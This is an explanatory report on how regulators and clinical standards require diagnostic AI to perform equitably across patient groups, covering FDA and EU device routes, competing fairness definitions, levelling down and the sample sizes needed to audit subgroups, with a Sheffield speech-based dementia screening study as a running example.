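# Regulatory and clinical requirements for diagnostic AI to perform equitably across patient groups

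## How diagnostic software comes to be regulated as a medical device

Diagnostic AI is software that learns from past cases to judge whether a patient has a disease, using a scan, a heart trace, a laboratory result or a voice recording. Most countries treat such software as a medical device, and its maker usually has to satisfy a regulator or an approved inspector before selling it. The United States has authorised about 1,450 AI devices, most of them in radiology, cardiology and neurology, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). Developers tend to report a tool's accuracy across all the patients in a study. That average can hide much worse accuracy in a subgroup, meaning patients who share a trait such as age band, sex, ethnicity or language. Device law, anti-discrimination law and clinical standards all apply to this problem, but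 they differ greatly in how binding they are.

CognoMemory, an online test built at the University of Sheffield, uses a virtual agent to ask 14 questions and software to search the spoken answers for signs of dementia or mild cognitive impairment, a lesser decline. *False positive bias in AI-powered speech-based cognitive screening for multilingual English speakers* (Pahar, Illingworth and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of the tool's models on 421 healthy people. Of these, 219 spoke only English, and 202, recruited through community centres in Sheffield and Bradford, also spoke Somali, Chinese or a language common in South Asian communities. The best-performing models wrongly flagged 29 of the monolingual speakers (13%) and 67 of the multilingual speakers (33%). Among the multilingual speakers, the rate ranged from 28% for Chinese speakers to 37% for Somali speakers. Each community supplied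 only about 50 people, so the rate for each one is rough, but the gap between the monolingual and multilingual groups is too large to be chance.

Pahar and colleagues report strong overall performance, which is fair for the monolingual volunteers, since the models correctly cleared 84% of the older ones and 88% of the younger ones. In a clinic where 95 of every 100 healthy patients speak only English, the tool would wrongly flag about 14% of healthy patients overall. A manager who saw only that figure would have no reason to suspect that the rate was one in three among the multilingual patients. It is unknown how many real cases the tool would miss in these communities, because no multilingual person with dementia or mild cognitive impairment in the study had enough English to finish the test.

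### Measures of accuracy, and how a gap arises

Researchers score a diagnostic tool by comparing its output with a reference standard, the best available method of establishing whether a patient has the condition. Suppose 1,000 people take a test and 100 of them have the condition. The tool detects 80 of the 100 and wrongly flags 13% of the other 900, roughly the Sheffield rate for monolingual speakers.

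| | Has the condition | Does not have it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool flags | 80 | 117 | 197 |
| Tool clears | 20 | 783 | 803 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

Sensitivity is the share of people with the condition whom the tool correctly flags, here 80 of 100, or 80%. Specificity is the share of people without the condition whom it correctly clears, here 783 of 900, or 87%. The false positive rate is one minus specificity, so 117 of 900, or 13%. Prevalence is the share of the population that has the condition, 10% in this table. Positive predictive value is the share of flagged people who have the condition, here 80 of 197, or 41%.

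For someone who has just received a worrying result, positive predictive value is the measure that matters most, and it is also the least stable. If the table used the multilingual false positive rate of 33% and nothing else changed, the tool would wrongly flag 297 healthy people instead of 117. Positive predictive value would fall to 21%, so about four in five flagged people would be healthy. This assumes the tool still catches 80% of real cases, which nobody has measured. Positive predictive value also depends on prevalence. If only 20 of the 1,000 people had the condition, just one flag in nine would be correct, even at the 13% false positive rate. Accuracy, the share of all answers that are correct, is a poor guide here because the tool in the table scores 86%, while a program that cleared everyone without listening to them would score 90%.

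A gap like Sheffield's can arise without anyone intending it. Training adjusts a model to make as few errors as possible across all its examples. If one group supplies 95% of the examples, a one-point improvement for that group lowers the overall error as much as a 19-point improvement for the smaller group. The model therefore picks up cues that work for the majority, some of which mean something else in other people. In the Sheffield recordings, place names were among the most distinctive words used by people with dementia, but healthy South Asian speakers often mentioned Pakistan or Lahore when they talked about their schooldays. Pahar and colleagues think such differences may have contributed to the false alarms. Developers also tend to set a single cut-off score for everybody, so if healthy people in the smaller group score slightly higher on average, more of them are wrongly flagged.

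Adding a few people from the smaller group to the training data does not always fix this. For each round of testing, Pahar and colleagues included four-fifths of the healthy multilingual speakers from each community in the training data. Everyone in that data with dementia or mild cognitive impairment spoke only English. This should, if anything, have made the models more likely to treat multilingual speech as a sign of health, but the gap remained.

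### When software counts as a device

Whether anyone checks a diagnostic tool for performance gaps between patient groups before it reaches patients depends first on whether the law treats it as a medical device. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has no separate regime for AI and applies the ordinary device rules. Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article "intended for use in the diagnosis of disease or other conditions", or in treating or preventing disease, or to affect the body without acting mainly as a drug does. The 21st Century Cures Act narrowed this definition by excluding software for hospital administration, for encouraging a healthy lifestyle unrelated to disease, for keeping patient records, and for storing or displaying certain data, as well as some software that advises clinicians.

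Whether software is a medical device depends largely on its intended use. The eCFR's *Meaning of intended uses* (2021), an FDA regulation, defines this as the objective intent of the people legally responsible for the label. Evidence of that intent can include labels, advertisements, spoken or written statements, the product's design and how the firm distributes it. Identical code can therefore be a device when one firm distributes it but not when another does. An app that grades a language learner's pronunciation is not a device, but it becomes one if its maker starts advertising it as a way to detect dementia early.

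The FDA also distinguishes a device's general purpose from its indications for use. The FDA's *How to Determine if Your Product is a Medical Device* explains that the indications name the disease and describe the patients for whom the maker intends the device. The manufacturer proposes who belongs to this intended use population, and that choice has a large effect on what it must prove. A dementia test for "adults over 55" needs evidence about a more varied set of people than one for "adults over 55 who are native speakers of English". A clinic may still use the narrower product on all its patients. Under the same regulation, a firm does not take on a new intended use merely because it knows that clinicians are using its authorised device that way.

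The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions that software advising clinicians must all meet to fall outside the definition of a medical device. It must not analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a system that takes measurements from the body. It must work from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms or published clinical guidelines. It must support a health professional's decision, and it must let that professional independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that they need not rely mainly on the software. The first condition is a problem for speech tools, because the FDA's examples of devices include software that diagnoses bronchitis or a sinus infection by analysing sound waves from people coughing or reciting certain sentences. A program that infers dementia from a recorded voice is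 hard to distinguish from this. Software that gives its recommendations to patients or their carers cannot use the exemption.

### Three routes to the US market

The FDA sorts devices into Class I (low risk), Class II (moderate) and Class III (high), and the class largely determines what the maker must file. The FDA has put most AI devices in Class II. A short summary of the filing, called the marketing submission, is public, and the rest is confidential.

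Most AI devices reach the market through a 510(k), a notification named after a section of the Act. The manufacturer argues that its product is "substantially equivalent" to a predicate, a device already lawfully on sale. According to the FDA's *Premarket Notification 510(k)*, the two must have the same intended use. They must also have the same technological characteristics, or differ in ways that raise no different questions of safety and effectiveness. If they differ, data must show that the new device is as safe and effective as the predicate. If the FDA agrees that the devices are equivalent, it sends a letter clearing the new one, usually within 90 days. In *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions* (2025), the FDA accepts that an AI device can be equivalent to one without AI. The predicate also need not have a good record in every patient group. Almost any lawfully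 marketed device qualifies, including one never tested on multilingual speakers. The FDA's recommendations about subgroups are separate from this comparison and apply in addition to it.

The maker of a new kind of low- or moderate-risk device that has no predicate can file a De Novo request. According to the FDA's *De Novo Classification Request*, the general controls that apply to all devices, such as registration and the reporting of adverse events, must give reasonable assurance of safety and effectiveness, either alone or together with special controls for that type of device. The probable benefits must also outweigh the probable risks. When the FDA grants a request, it creates a new device type, announces the special controls for it and posts a summary of the evidence. The product can then serve as a predicate for others, and later devices of the same type must also undergo any testing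 that the special controls require.

Class III devices need premarket approval, which the FDA's *Premarket Approval (PMA)* describes as the most stringent type of application. The maker must give the FDA enough valid scientific evidence to assure it that the device is safe and effective for its intended use, and cannot rely on similarity to an older product. One factor in the FDA's judgement is the people for whom the maker represents or intends the device. This explicitly links the evidence to the label, because the FDA considers any group the label covers when it judges safety and effectiveness. Few AI tools take this route, however.

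### The European route

In the European Union, a manufacturer places the CE mark on its own product, declaring that it meets the Medical Device Regulation of 2017. No central agency authorises each device, but for most products above the lowest risk class the manufacturer first needs a certificate from a notified body, a private organisation that a national authority has designated to check conformity. The notified body audits the manufacturer's quality system and examines its technical file, including the clinical evidence.

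In the EU, too, whether a product is a medical device depends on the purpose its manufacturer states, and standalone software can qualify, as the Norwegian Medical Products Agency's *Qualification of medical devices* explains (Norway applies the EU's device rules). Under the older rules, most standalone software was in Class I, where manufacturers generally assess their own compliance. The law firm Sidley (2019) called Rule 11 of the new regulation the biggest change for software because it moves most of these products into higher classes. Under the rule as adopted in 2017, software that informs a diagnosis starts in Class IIa and goes higher if a wrong answer could do serious harm. A dementia screening tool would therefore need assessment by a notified body. The EU's AI Act adds separate duties.

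### Which documents bind

The documents that set out these rules differ greatly in legal force. In the United States, statutes passed by Congress and enforced by the courts rank highest. Regulations, which the FDA writes under powers Congress gave it, are also binding, and they include the definition of intended use. Guidance explains the FDA's view of how to comply. It binds neither the public nor the agency, so "should" in an FDA guidance means a recommendation, and a manufacturer may take any other approach that satisfies the law. Draft guidance carries even less weight because the FDA publishes it only to collect comments. The FDA's January 2025 document on AI devices, which includes its thinking on whether a device benefits demographic groups similarly, was published as a draft marked "Draft – Not for Implementation".

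Technical standards, such as those for managing risk or documenting software, mostly come from committees outside government. They are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them compulsory, but the FDA recognises some of them, and a manufacturer can declare conformity with one in its submission. A discussion paper presents an idea for comment and has no legal force, although the idea may later become law. In 2019, for example, an FDA discussion paper proposed letting makers of AI devices describe future changes in advance, in a predetermined change control plan, so that they would not have to file again for each one. Congress wrote such plans into the statute in 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on what to put in them in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service.

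An EU regulation corresponds to a US statute, not an FDA regulation, because it is legislation that binds directly in every member state. Guidance ranks below regulations. One example is *Guidance on Qualification and Classification of Software in Regulation (EU) 2017/745* (2019, revised June 2025), issued by the Medical Device Coordination Group, whose members represent the EU's national governments. It carries a notice that its views are not legally binding.

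Guidance documents, which rank low in this hierarchy, can change very quickly. On 6 January 2026, the FDA replaced its guidance on software that advises clinicians. The next day, it withdrew its guidance on the clinical evaluation of medical software, according to JD Supra's *"Deregulation" on the Menu* (2026). Developers who had planned their studies around the withdrawn guidance lost its recommendations, but the statutory requirement for safety and effectiveness did not change. On 29 January, the FDA reissued the clinician guidance with a minor correction. The reissued version still lists the withdrawn guidance among the agency's existing policies and links to an international regulators' forum that hosts a copy.

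## What equal performance means and how much data it takes to show it

The FDA's draft guidance on AI devices refers to evidence that a device benefits demographic groups "similarly". That word can have several meanings, and a tool can meet one but not another. *Toward Fair Speech Technologies* (Lin, Tsai and colleagues, 2026) sets out seven definitions of fairness for speech technology alone. The main possible meanings for a diagnostic test are below.

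| Standard | Condition |
|---|---|
| Equal sensitivity | Among people with the disease, the tool flags the same share of each group |
| Equal false positive rate | Among people without the disease, the tool flags the same share of each group |
| Equalised odds | Sensitivity and the false positive rate both match across groups |
| Equal predictive value | Among the people the tool flags, the same share of each group has the disease |
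| Equal calibration | Among people with the same score, the same share of each group has the disease |
| Minimum standard | Every group reaches a set level, such as 80% sensitivity, whatever the gaps between groups |

Sensitivity and the false positive rate measure how often the tool flags people with and without the condition, respectively. Predictive value and calibration measure how often a given output is right. A healthy person deciding whether to take a test has more reason to care about the false positive rate than about predictive value.

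Calibration applies to tools that give a score, such as a 30% probability of dementia. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) defines a score as calibrated if people with the same score are equally likely to have the outcome, whichever group they belong to. *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) also requires the score to be accurate, so that in each group 30 of every 100 people who score 30% have the condition. A calibrated score can still give unequal predictive value once a clinic sets a cut-off. If a clinic flags everyone above 20%, and most flagged patients score about 25% in one group and about 60% in another, a positive result is much more likely to be correct in the second group, even though every score is accurate.

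### Why the standards conflict

Suppose a diagnostic tool has 85% sensitivity and 85% specificity in two groups of 1,000 people, and the disease affects 10% of Group A and 30% of Group B.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| People with the disease | 100 | 300 |
| Correctly flagged | 85 | 255 |
| People without it | 900 | 700 |
| Wrongly flagged | 135 | 105 |
| All flagged | 220 | 360 |
| Positive predictive value | 39% | 71% |

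The tool meets equalised odds exactly, yet 71% of positive results are correct in Group B and only 39% in Group A. Raising Group A to 71% without missing more cases would require the tool to flag 35 of its healthy members instead of 135, a false positive rate of 3.9% compared with 15% in Group B. Lowering Group B to 39% would require it to flag 405 of the group's 700 healthy members, or 58%.

A study can easily hide this difference. Researchers often recruit about as many people with a condition as without it, to get enough cases. If each group included 500 people with the condition and 500 without it, this tool would show a predictive value of 85% in both groups, and the difference would appear only in the clinic.

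Chouldechova put the relationship in one equation, where *p* is prevalence and PPV is positive predictive value:

false positive rate = *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV) / PPV × sensitivity

If a tool has the same positive predictive value and sensitivity in two groups with different prevalence, its false positive rates in those groups must differ, unless it never produces a false positive.

Her example was COMPAS, a commercial score of a criminal defendant's risk of reoffending. ProPublica journalists had found that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white ones to be labeled high-risk. The maker, Northpointe, replied that a high-risk label was equally accurate for both groups. Both claims were correct. In the Florida data they used, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, so if the labels were equally accurate for both groups, the error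 rates had to differ.

Kleinberg and colleagues proved a parallel result for scores and gave medical testing as one application. They considered three requirements: the score is calibrated within each group, people with the condition have the same average score in both groups, and so do people without it. A score can meet all three only if prevalence is equal in the two groups or prediction is perfect.

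Calibration means that the scores in a group, written as probabilities, add up to the number of people in it who have the condition. If a proportion *p* of the group has the condition and those people average a score of *y*, the people without it must average *p* / (1 − *p*) × (1 − *y*). With *y* at 0.6 in both groups, people without the condition average 0.04 in Group A and 0.17 in Group B. These two averages are equal only when *y* is 1, meaning the score is never wrong.

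The result holds for scores from any source, including a doctor's judgement. A score can nearly meet all three conditions only if prevalence is nearly equal across groups or prediction is nearly perfect. According to *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026), later work extended the conflict to equal error rates and a weaker form of calibration.

The theorem alone does not excuse a tool that wrongly flags one group twice as often as another. As the worked example shows, error rates can be equal at any prevalence if the developer accepts unequal predictive values. If the prevalence in Group B were 12% instead of 30%, its predictive value would be 44% against Group A's 39%, a gap few clinicians would notice.

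Real tools often miss a smaller share of cases in one patient group but raise false alarms more often in that same group. In *Detection and Validation of Hidden Subgroup Disparities in Clinical AI*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2026) trained a model on public chest X-rays to detect an enlarged heart. In the test images, its sensitivity was 60% for Black patients and 43% for white patients, and its specificity was 89% for Black patients and 94% for white patients. The model flagged Black patients more readily, so it found a larger share of their real cases but also raised more false alarms. Which group it served worse depends on how much harm each kind of error does.

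So the choice of standard has to depend on what happens after the result. Roy, Girmachew and Chavan (2026), in *KAISEN*, assess three hospital scores this way. A sepsis alert sends staff to the bedside, and delay can be fatal, so they would compare missed cases across groups at a fixed rate of alarms. For a score that decides who gets extra support after discharge, they also prioritise missed cases, because a false positive mainly wastes staff time. For a score that predicts death in intensive care, they choose calibration, because doctors and families act on the number itself. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) takes a similar view of screening, suggesting that equal rates of missed cases may matter most where a positive result only triggers a second look. That assumes the second look places little burden on the patient, but for suspected dementia it can mean a long wait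 and a frightening few months.

### Parity or a minimum standard

Parity requires some performance measure to be equal across groups. The argument for it is that a gap is a sign of a problem even when every group's figure looks respectable. If the only requirement were a minimum sensitivity of 80%, a tool could pass while detecting 97% of cases in one group and 81% in another. Parity also doesn't require anyone to decide what level is good enough. In *Underdiagnosis bias of artificial intelligence algorithms applied to chest radiographs*, Seyyed-Kalantari, Zhang and colleagues (2021) argue for equal rates of missed diagnosis even where a disease is rarer in one group, because members of that group are still worse off when the tool misses them more often.

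The best-known argument against parity is the levelling-down objection, made by the philosopher Derek Parfit and others. If equality is good in itself, then making the better-off group worse off improves matters in at least one respect, even when nobody gains. *The Unfairness of Fair Machine Learning* (Mittelstadt, Wachter and Russell, 2023) applies this objection to a hypothetical lung cancer tool that misses a larger share of cancers in Black patients than in white ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 100 Black patients and 1,000 white patients will develop cancer, and the tool detects 75% and 90% of them respectively. The developer lowers the cut-off for Black patients as far as tolerable false alarms allow, which raises their sensitivity to 80% and finds five more cancers. The only quick way to close the remaining ten-point gap is to miss 100 more cancers in white patients, which would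 find no more in Black patients.

Fairness software can level down by default, meaning it narrows the gap between groups by making results worse for at least one of them. Fairness toolkits typically search for the most accurate model that satisfies an equality condition. Changing the answers the model is least sure of reduces accuracy least, and both groups contain such cases, so the search raises the measure being equalized for one group and lowers it for the other. Mittelstadt and colleagues ran the introductory code of Fairlearn, a widely used toolkit, on census data and got this pattern on all three measures they tried. They also cite a study of computer vision in which most fairness methods narrowed the gap by lowering average sensitivity in every group. Developers who report only the size of the gap will miss this. *Open Challenges on Fairness of Artificial Intelligence in Medical Imaging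 Applications* (2024) raises the possibility that levelling down breaches the medical duty to do no harm, and describes the problem as unsolved.

Defenders of parity can reply that most egalitarians value welfare as well as equality, so they can judge an equal but worse outcome to be worse overall. This defends egalitarianism, but not toolkits that give no separate weight to how well each group fares. Defenders can also argue that levelling down sometimes works as protest. In Benton County, Oregon, officials facing a challenge to same-sex marriage suspended all marriage licences until the state had settled its law. A developer could likewise degrade a tool for the majority to stop anyone selling it before it worked for the minority. Mittelstadt and colleagues allow for this in principle but think almost all levelling down in machine learning is accidental.

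The most serious answer is that when a resource is limited, giving more to one group can require giving less to another. Mittelstadt and colleagues accept this for college sports budgets but not for cancer detection, because finding one patient's cancer does not reduce anyone else's chance of detection. That is true of the software but less true of the clinic using it, where a fixed number of appointments has to cover everyone the tool flags.

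Bowel cancer screening programmes have already faced this choice, without any AI. The usual test measures blood in a stool sample, and women with bowel cancer tend to have less of it, so a single cut-off misses more of their cancers. Sweden refers women for colonoscopy at 40 micrograms per gram and men at 80. Abdulrahman and Trengove (2025), in *Levelling up as a fair solution in AI enabled cancer screening*, report that this made detection more equal but led to more colonoscopies that found nothing. They reject the alternative of raising the men's cut-off, which would stay within colonoscopy capacity, because it would miss more cancers in men. They recommend adjusting a cut-off only where there is evidence that the test underdiagnoses a group, where follow-up carries little risk, and where a clinician checks the result. Adjusting the cut-off would not solve the problem for the multilingual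 speakers in Sheffield, whose known problem is false alarms, because a stricter cut-off would clear more of the healthy speakers but miss more real cases.

Mittelstadt and colleagues would replace parity with what they call minimum rate constraints, which set a minimum that every group must reach. On the same census data, raising the minimum improved the lower group's rate until it matched the other group's, without reducing the other's. This reduced overall accuracy more than ordinary parity did for the same degree of equality. *OxonFair* (2024), a software toolkit, lets a developer set such a minimum directly, and its documentation gives an example requiring at least 70% sensitivity for every group on a set of skin images.

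Floors have weaknesses too. Somebody has to choose the number, since no calculation can supply it. A floor on sensitivity alone is trivial to meet, because a tool that flags everybody has 100% sensitivity. The rule therefore needs a floor on specificity as well, and a given tool may be unable to reach both. *What's Distributive Justice Got to Do with It?* (2024) points out that a floor can even bring back levelling down. If equal shares of each group must be above the threshold, a developer can comply by lowering the share in every group. *On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning* (2025) proposes combining parity with a baseline for each group, which rules that out. For medicine, the easiest combination to defend seems to be floors on both error rates, with the remaining gap published as a warning.

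The same dispute arises when a tool works well enough for one group but not for another. Withholding it from everyone until it works for all is a form of levelling down, because the group it already serves well has to wait. Vandersluis and Savulescu (2024), in *The selective deployment of AI in healthcare*, argue that developers may sometimes release such a tool only for the groups it serves well. Their straightforward example is a breast cancer model that Cambridge researchers built on data from almost a million women. Men account for about one in a hundred breast cancer cases, so there was too little data on men to include them safely.

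Their hard case is melanoma in dark skin, where data are scarce partly because of past injustice. When Google scientists validated the algorithm behind the company's skin app, DermAssist, only one of 4,146 samples came from the darkest skin type. Vandersluis and Savulescu would accept releasing the app only for light-skinned patients if it would do dark-skinned patients more harm than good, alongside an urgent effort to collect the missing data. *Generalization*, an article on AI that patients use directly, warns that the same marginalised groups could be left out repeatedly.

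### What small numbers hide

Each of these standards needs evidence from every group, and a small group provides little. Suppose a tool detects 16 of the 20 patients in a group who have the disease. Its sensitivity there is 80%, but the 95% confidence interval, roughly the range of true values that fit the data, runs from 58% to 92%. If it detects 160 of 200, the sensitivity is still 80%, but the interval narrows to 74% to 85%. (Both intervals use Wilson's method, which works better for small samples than the simplest textbook formula.) A hospital that sees only "80%" cannot tell whether the figure comes from 20 patients or 200, and with 20 the tool could be detecting about nine in ten cases or only slightly more than half.

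Only patients who have the disease count towards sensitivity. At 10% prevalence, a study with 1,000 people from one ethnic group contains 100 such patients. Healthy people are easier to find, so studies tend to measure false positive rates more precisely than rates of missed cases.

Comparing two groups takes more data than measuring performance in one. A study's power is its chance of detecting a real gap, and researchers usually aim for 80%. For two groups of equal size, the number of diseased patients needed in each is about 15.7 × *s*(1 − *s*) / *d*², where *s* is the average of the two sensitivities and *d* is the gap between them. For sensitivities of 85% and 80%, *s* is 0.825 and *d* is 0.05, so each group needs about 900 diseased patients. The table gives this and other results from the formula, which assumes 95% confidence and 80% power.

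| What the study has to show | True sensitivity | Diseased patients per group | People to test per group at 10% prevalence |
|---|---|---|---|
| A 20-point gap exists | 85% and 65% | about 75 | 750 |
| A 10-point gap exists | 85% and 75% | about 250 | 2,500 |
| A 5-point gap exists | 85% and 80% | about 900 | 9,000 |
| Two groups are within 5 points of each other | 85% in both | about 1,070 | 10,700 |
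| One group is above a floor of 80% | 85% | about 470 | 4,700 |

Adding patients from the majority group helps only up to a point. Even with unlimited data on the better-served group, a study would need about 500 diseased patients from the other group to detect the five-point gap. With 20 in each group, it would reliably detect only a gap of about 40 points. The bottom two rows show that proving a group meets a minimum standard takes fewer than half as many of its patients as proving it matches another group to within five points. A minimum standard is therefore easier to prove than parity, as well as harder to game by levelling down.

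Readers often mistake "no significant difference" for "no difference". Roy and colleagues tested this on synthetic patients, so they knew what gaps existed. Across 16 simulated diseases, the gap between age groups averaged 11 points and was not statistically significant for any disease. Their data could reliably detect only age gaps of 33 points or more, so the test had little chance of finding an 11-point gap. For combinations of race and insurance status, the smallest group held about three diseased patients on average, and the smallest detectable gap was 102 points, more than the largest possible gap. They point out that a clean audit may mean that there is no disparity, that the audit looked at the wrong features, or that the group was too small, and the result looks the same in each case. Because the patients were synthetic, the gap sizes are not evidence about real patients, but the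 arithmetic applies to any audit.

Some statisticians would drop the yes-or-no test. *Bayesian sample size calculations for external validation studies of risk prediction models* (2025) holds that such studies exist to estimate performance precisely, and it lets researchers set a target interval width for each minority group before they recruit anyone. This kind of planning can expose a weakness early. *A decomposition of Fisher's information to inform sample size* considers a model of breast cancer outcomes and a planned study of 920 women, about 26% of them premenopausal. The expected average error in a woman's predicted risk is 3.2 percentage points for the premenopausal women and 2.7 for the others. A developer who finds that gap too large can plan to recruit more premenopausal women.

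### Many comparisons, and groups within groups

Testing more groups raises the risk of the opposite error, a false alarm. When there is no gap, a test at the usual 5% level gives a false alarm one time in 20. Across 20 independent tests of a tool that performs equally in every group, the chance of at least one false alarm is 64%. The standard remedy, the Bonferroni correction, divides the 5% by the number of tests. This controls false alarms but makes real gaps harder to detect. With ten comparisons, the study that needed 900 diseased patients per group needs about 1,540. Roy and colleagues use a milder correction, which limits the expected share of false findings among the gaps an audit reports.

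In a drug trial, corrections for multiple comparisons protect patients by stopping a company from testing many outcomes and advertising one that succeeded by chance. In an audit for harm, they mainly protect the developer, because they make poor performance in any one group harder to detect. No correction is necessary if a tool passes only when every group's confidence interval lies above the performance floor, since testing extra groups then does not make it easier for a bad tool to pass. However, the developer of a good tool may need a much larger study, because if each of ten groups independently has an 80% chance of passing, all ten pass only about 11% of the time.

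A tool can also perform equally well across groups defined by any single trait but worse for some combinations of traits. Suppose 100 older women, 100 younger women, 100 older men and 100 younger men have a disease. The tool detects it in 90 of the older women and 90 of the younger men, but in only 70 of each of the other two groups. Its sensitivity is 80% for women, men, older people and younger people. An audit that checked sex and age separately would find no difference, although the tool misses three times as many younger women as older women.

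Checking every combination of traits soon leaves too little data for each group. With two sexes, four age bands and five ethnic groups, there are 89 subgroups that one, two or all three traits can define. Even if the tool performed equally well in all of them, between four and five on average would look significantly different by chance. Some subgroups would also be tiny. In a study of 900 diseased patients, where half are women, 40% are over 75 and 10% belong to one ethnic group, about 18 would be older women of that ethnicity if the traits were unrelated. That is roughly the size of the group of 20 whose interval ran from 58% to 92%. Below a certain size, a group cannot produce a significant result at all. If a tool clears half of all patients, it will clear four in a row about 6% of the time by chance, so no result from a group of four could be significant at the 5% level. *Statistical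 and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) maps this limit for groups of different sizes, so an auditor can see in advance which groups are too small to judge.

Another approach is to use software to find the groups. Bissoto and colleagues clustered their 22,281 test X-rays using image features from the model and a second AI system, then checked which patients were in each cluster. Sensitivity ranged from 10% to 98% across the 15 clusters, against 39% to 60% across groups defined by recorded traits such as sex, race and type of scan. In one cluster, marked by tubes and other devices and by patients who needed an interpreter, sensitivity was 37%, compared with 47% overall. The wide range overstates the problem, because the clustering used the model's own predictions. The cluster with 98% sensitivity had a specificity of 2%, as expected when a cluster consists mostly of images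 the model flagged. The method is better for identifying groups to investigate than for measuring the size of performance gaps.

*Overcoming the Resolution Limit* (2026) recommends recording the result as unresolved when a group remains too small to show whether performance differs. In its simulations, a 15-point gap was statistically significant in about 9% of runs with a subgroup of 5 and about 95% with a subgroup of 120. It recommends that auditors publish the raw gap, its interval, the number of people and the smallest gap the study could have detected. They can then collect more data or merge similar groups, though merging Somali and Chinese speakers into one "multilingual" group, for example, could hide a difference between them. If auditors suspect harm but the group will never be large enough, the paper suggests using other evidence, such as which features the tool relies on and whether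 they mean the same thing in the smaller group.

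## What the US Food and Drug Administration asks developers to show

The maker of a diagnostic tool must show that it is safe and effective for the people on its label, or substantially equivalent to a device already on sale. No US statute sets a level of accuracy that the tool must reach in each patient group, and the FDA judges how much evidence about subgroups is needed. The FDA's fullest account of that evidence is its January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices. The draft recommended that makers report who is in their data, how the tool performed in each group, and what users and the public should know about the results. It set no maximum gap in performance between groups and no minimum for any of them.

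### The data

The FDA asks developers for similar descriptions of the data used to train a model and the data used to test it. For each dataset, the developer should name the hospitals or clinics that supplied the data and give the dates, the number of patients, the inclusion rules and the known limitations. The developer should also describe any steps it took to recruit a varied group of patients, and explain the reference standard and how uncertain that standard is. If doctors' judgements supplied the diagnoses, the developer should report how many doctors took part, what information they had and how often they disagreed.

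The developer has to explain why the data represent the intended use population. The FDA suggests comparing the two on disease severity and subtype; patients' sex, age, race, ethnicity, height and weight; and the equipment and sites used to collect the data.

Test data should generally come from sites that supplied none of the training data. Suppose a developer trains a heart-disease model on records from two hospitals, and the one that treats most of the sick patients uses a different brand of heart monitor. The model can learn to recognise the brand instead of the disease. It will look accurate on new patients from the same two hospitals but may fail elsewhere. The FDA warns that, similarly, if one patient group happened to be sicker in the training data, a model may treat membership in that group as a sign of disease. Test data with the same pattern will not expose the mistake.

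The FDA generally considers a single test site insufficient. It gives "at least three geographically diverse US clinical sites" as an example of what may be appropriate, but it does not require three sites or guarantee that three will be enough. Three university hospitals in three states could still see few patients from a particular community, so the FDA also suggests mixing types of site, such as large academic hospitals and community hospitals.

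A maker that tests its device on foreign patients should explain how they compare with American patients in demographics, medical practice, and the prevalence, presentation and progression of the disease. The FDA says AI devices may need a higher proportion of US data than other devices, because AI models are more sensitive to quirks in the data. The developers of a British dementia test, for example, would have to explain how volunteers from Sheffield and Bradford resemble the Americans covered by the proposed label.

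Some diagnostic software rejects poor-quality images or recordings before analysing them. The FDA points out that the rejected cases may be the difficult ones, so a stricter filter can make a tool look more accurate. If 100 patients have a disease, and the software rejects 20 of their recordings and detects the disease in 72 of the other 80, the maker could report a sensitivity of 90%. The FDA recommends also reporting how many cases the filter rejects and the result when all of them are counted as errors, which here is a sensitivity of 72%. It does not ask for these figures by subgroup, although a filter that rejects one group's recordings more often would make the tool less useful to that group without affecting its reported accuracy.

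Old medical records often omit race, ethnicity or other traits. The FDA accepts this, but asks the maker to explain why the information is missing, why the evidence is good enough without it, and how the maker has controlled the resulting risks. In a fictional example at the end of the draft, the study excludes patients with no recorded age or race. That makes the tables complete, but if hospitals record race less reliably for some groups, it also removes some of the patients the subgroup analysis is supposed to protect.

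### The subgroup plan and the powering rule

Before the study starts, the maker should write a statistical plan that fixes the main measures, acceptance criteria, sample size and method for handling multiple comparisons. The plan should also cover subgroups, which the FDA says should generally include sex, age, race, ethnicity, disease variables, clinical site and data-collection equipment. Where relevant, they should also include conditions of use, such as the user's skill, device settings and "other relevant confounding factors". The list does not mention language, but "other relevant confounding factors" is broad enough to include it.

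If a developer makes a specific claim about performance in a subgroup, the analysis for that subgroup should be statistically significant and the study should include enough of its members to have adequate power. Without such a claim, the subgroup does not need to be powered, but the developer should try to include "reasonable numbers of patients" so that any results it reports have meaning and context.

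The FDA defines neither "claim" nor "reasonable". A claim must be more than a subgroup result in the labelling, because the FDA recommends publishing results for important subgroups there anyway, and the exemption would be pointless if each result counted as a claim. The term most naturally means a statement such as "detects the disease equally well in Black and white patients", or an indication for one group.

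The FDA's fictional example is a good test of the rule because its study is large and well designed. The device analyses a ten-second heart trace to screen patients over 22 for "Disease X", a thickening of the heart wall. The study includes 25,000 patients from five US health systems, 20% of whom have the disease. To pass, the device needs a 95% confidence interval with a lower end of at least 75% for sensitivity and 50% for positive predictive value. It passes comfortably, with a sensitivity of 84% (interval 82.9% to 85%).

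The FDA's example gives sensitivity for each racial group but has placeholders for the confidence intervals. The table below fills them in using Wilson's method, assuming that 20% of each group have the disease.

| Group | Patients | With the disease | Sensitivity in the example | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White | 18,875 | 3,775 | 85.3% | 84% to 86% |
| Black or African American | 3,400 | 680 | 82.9% | 80% to 86% |
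| Asian | 1,575 | 315 | 83.9% | 79% to 88% |
| Two or more races | 750 | 150 | 84.1% | 77% to 89% |
| American Indian or Alaska Native | 325 | 65 | 81.6% | 71% to 89% |
| Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 75 | 15 | 83.6% | 59% to 95% |

(Fifteen patients could not really produce a figure of 83.6%, since 12 of 15 is 80% and 13 of 15 is 87%.)

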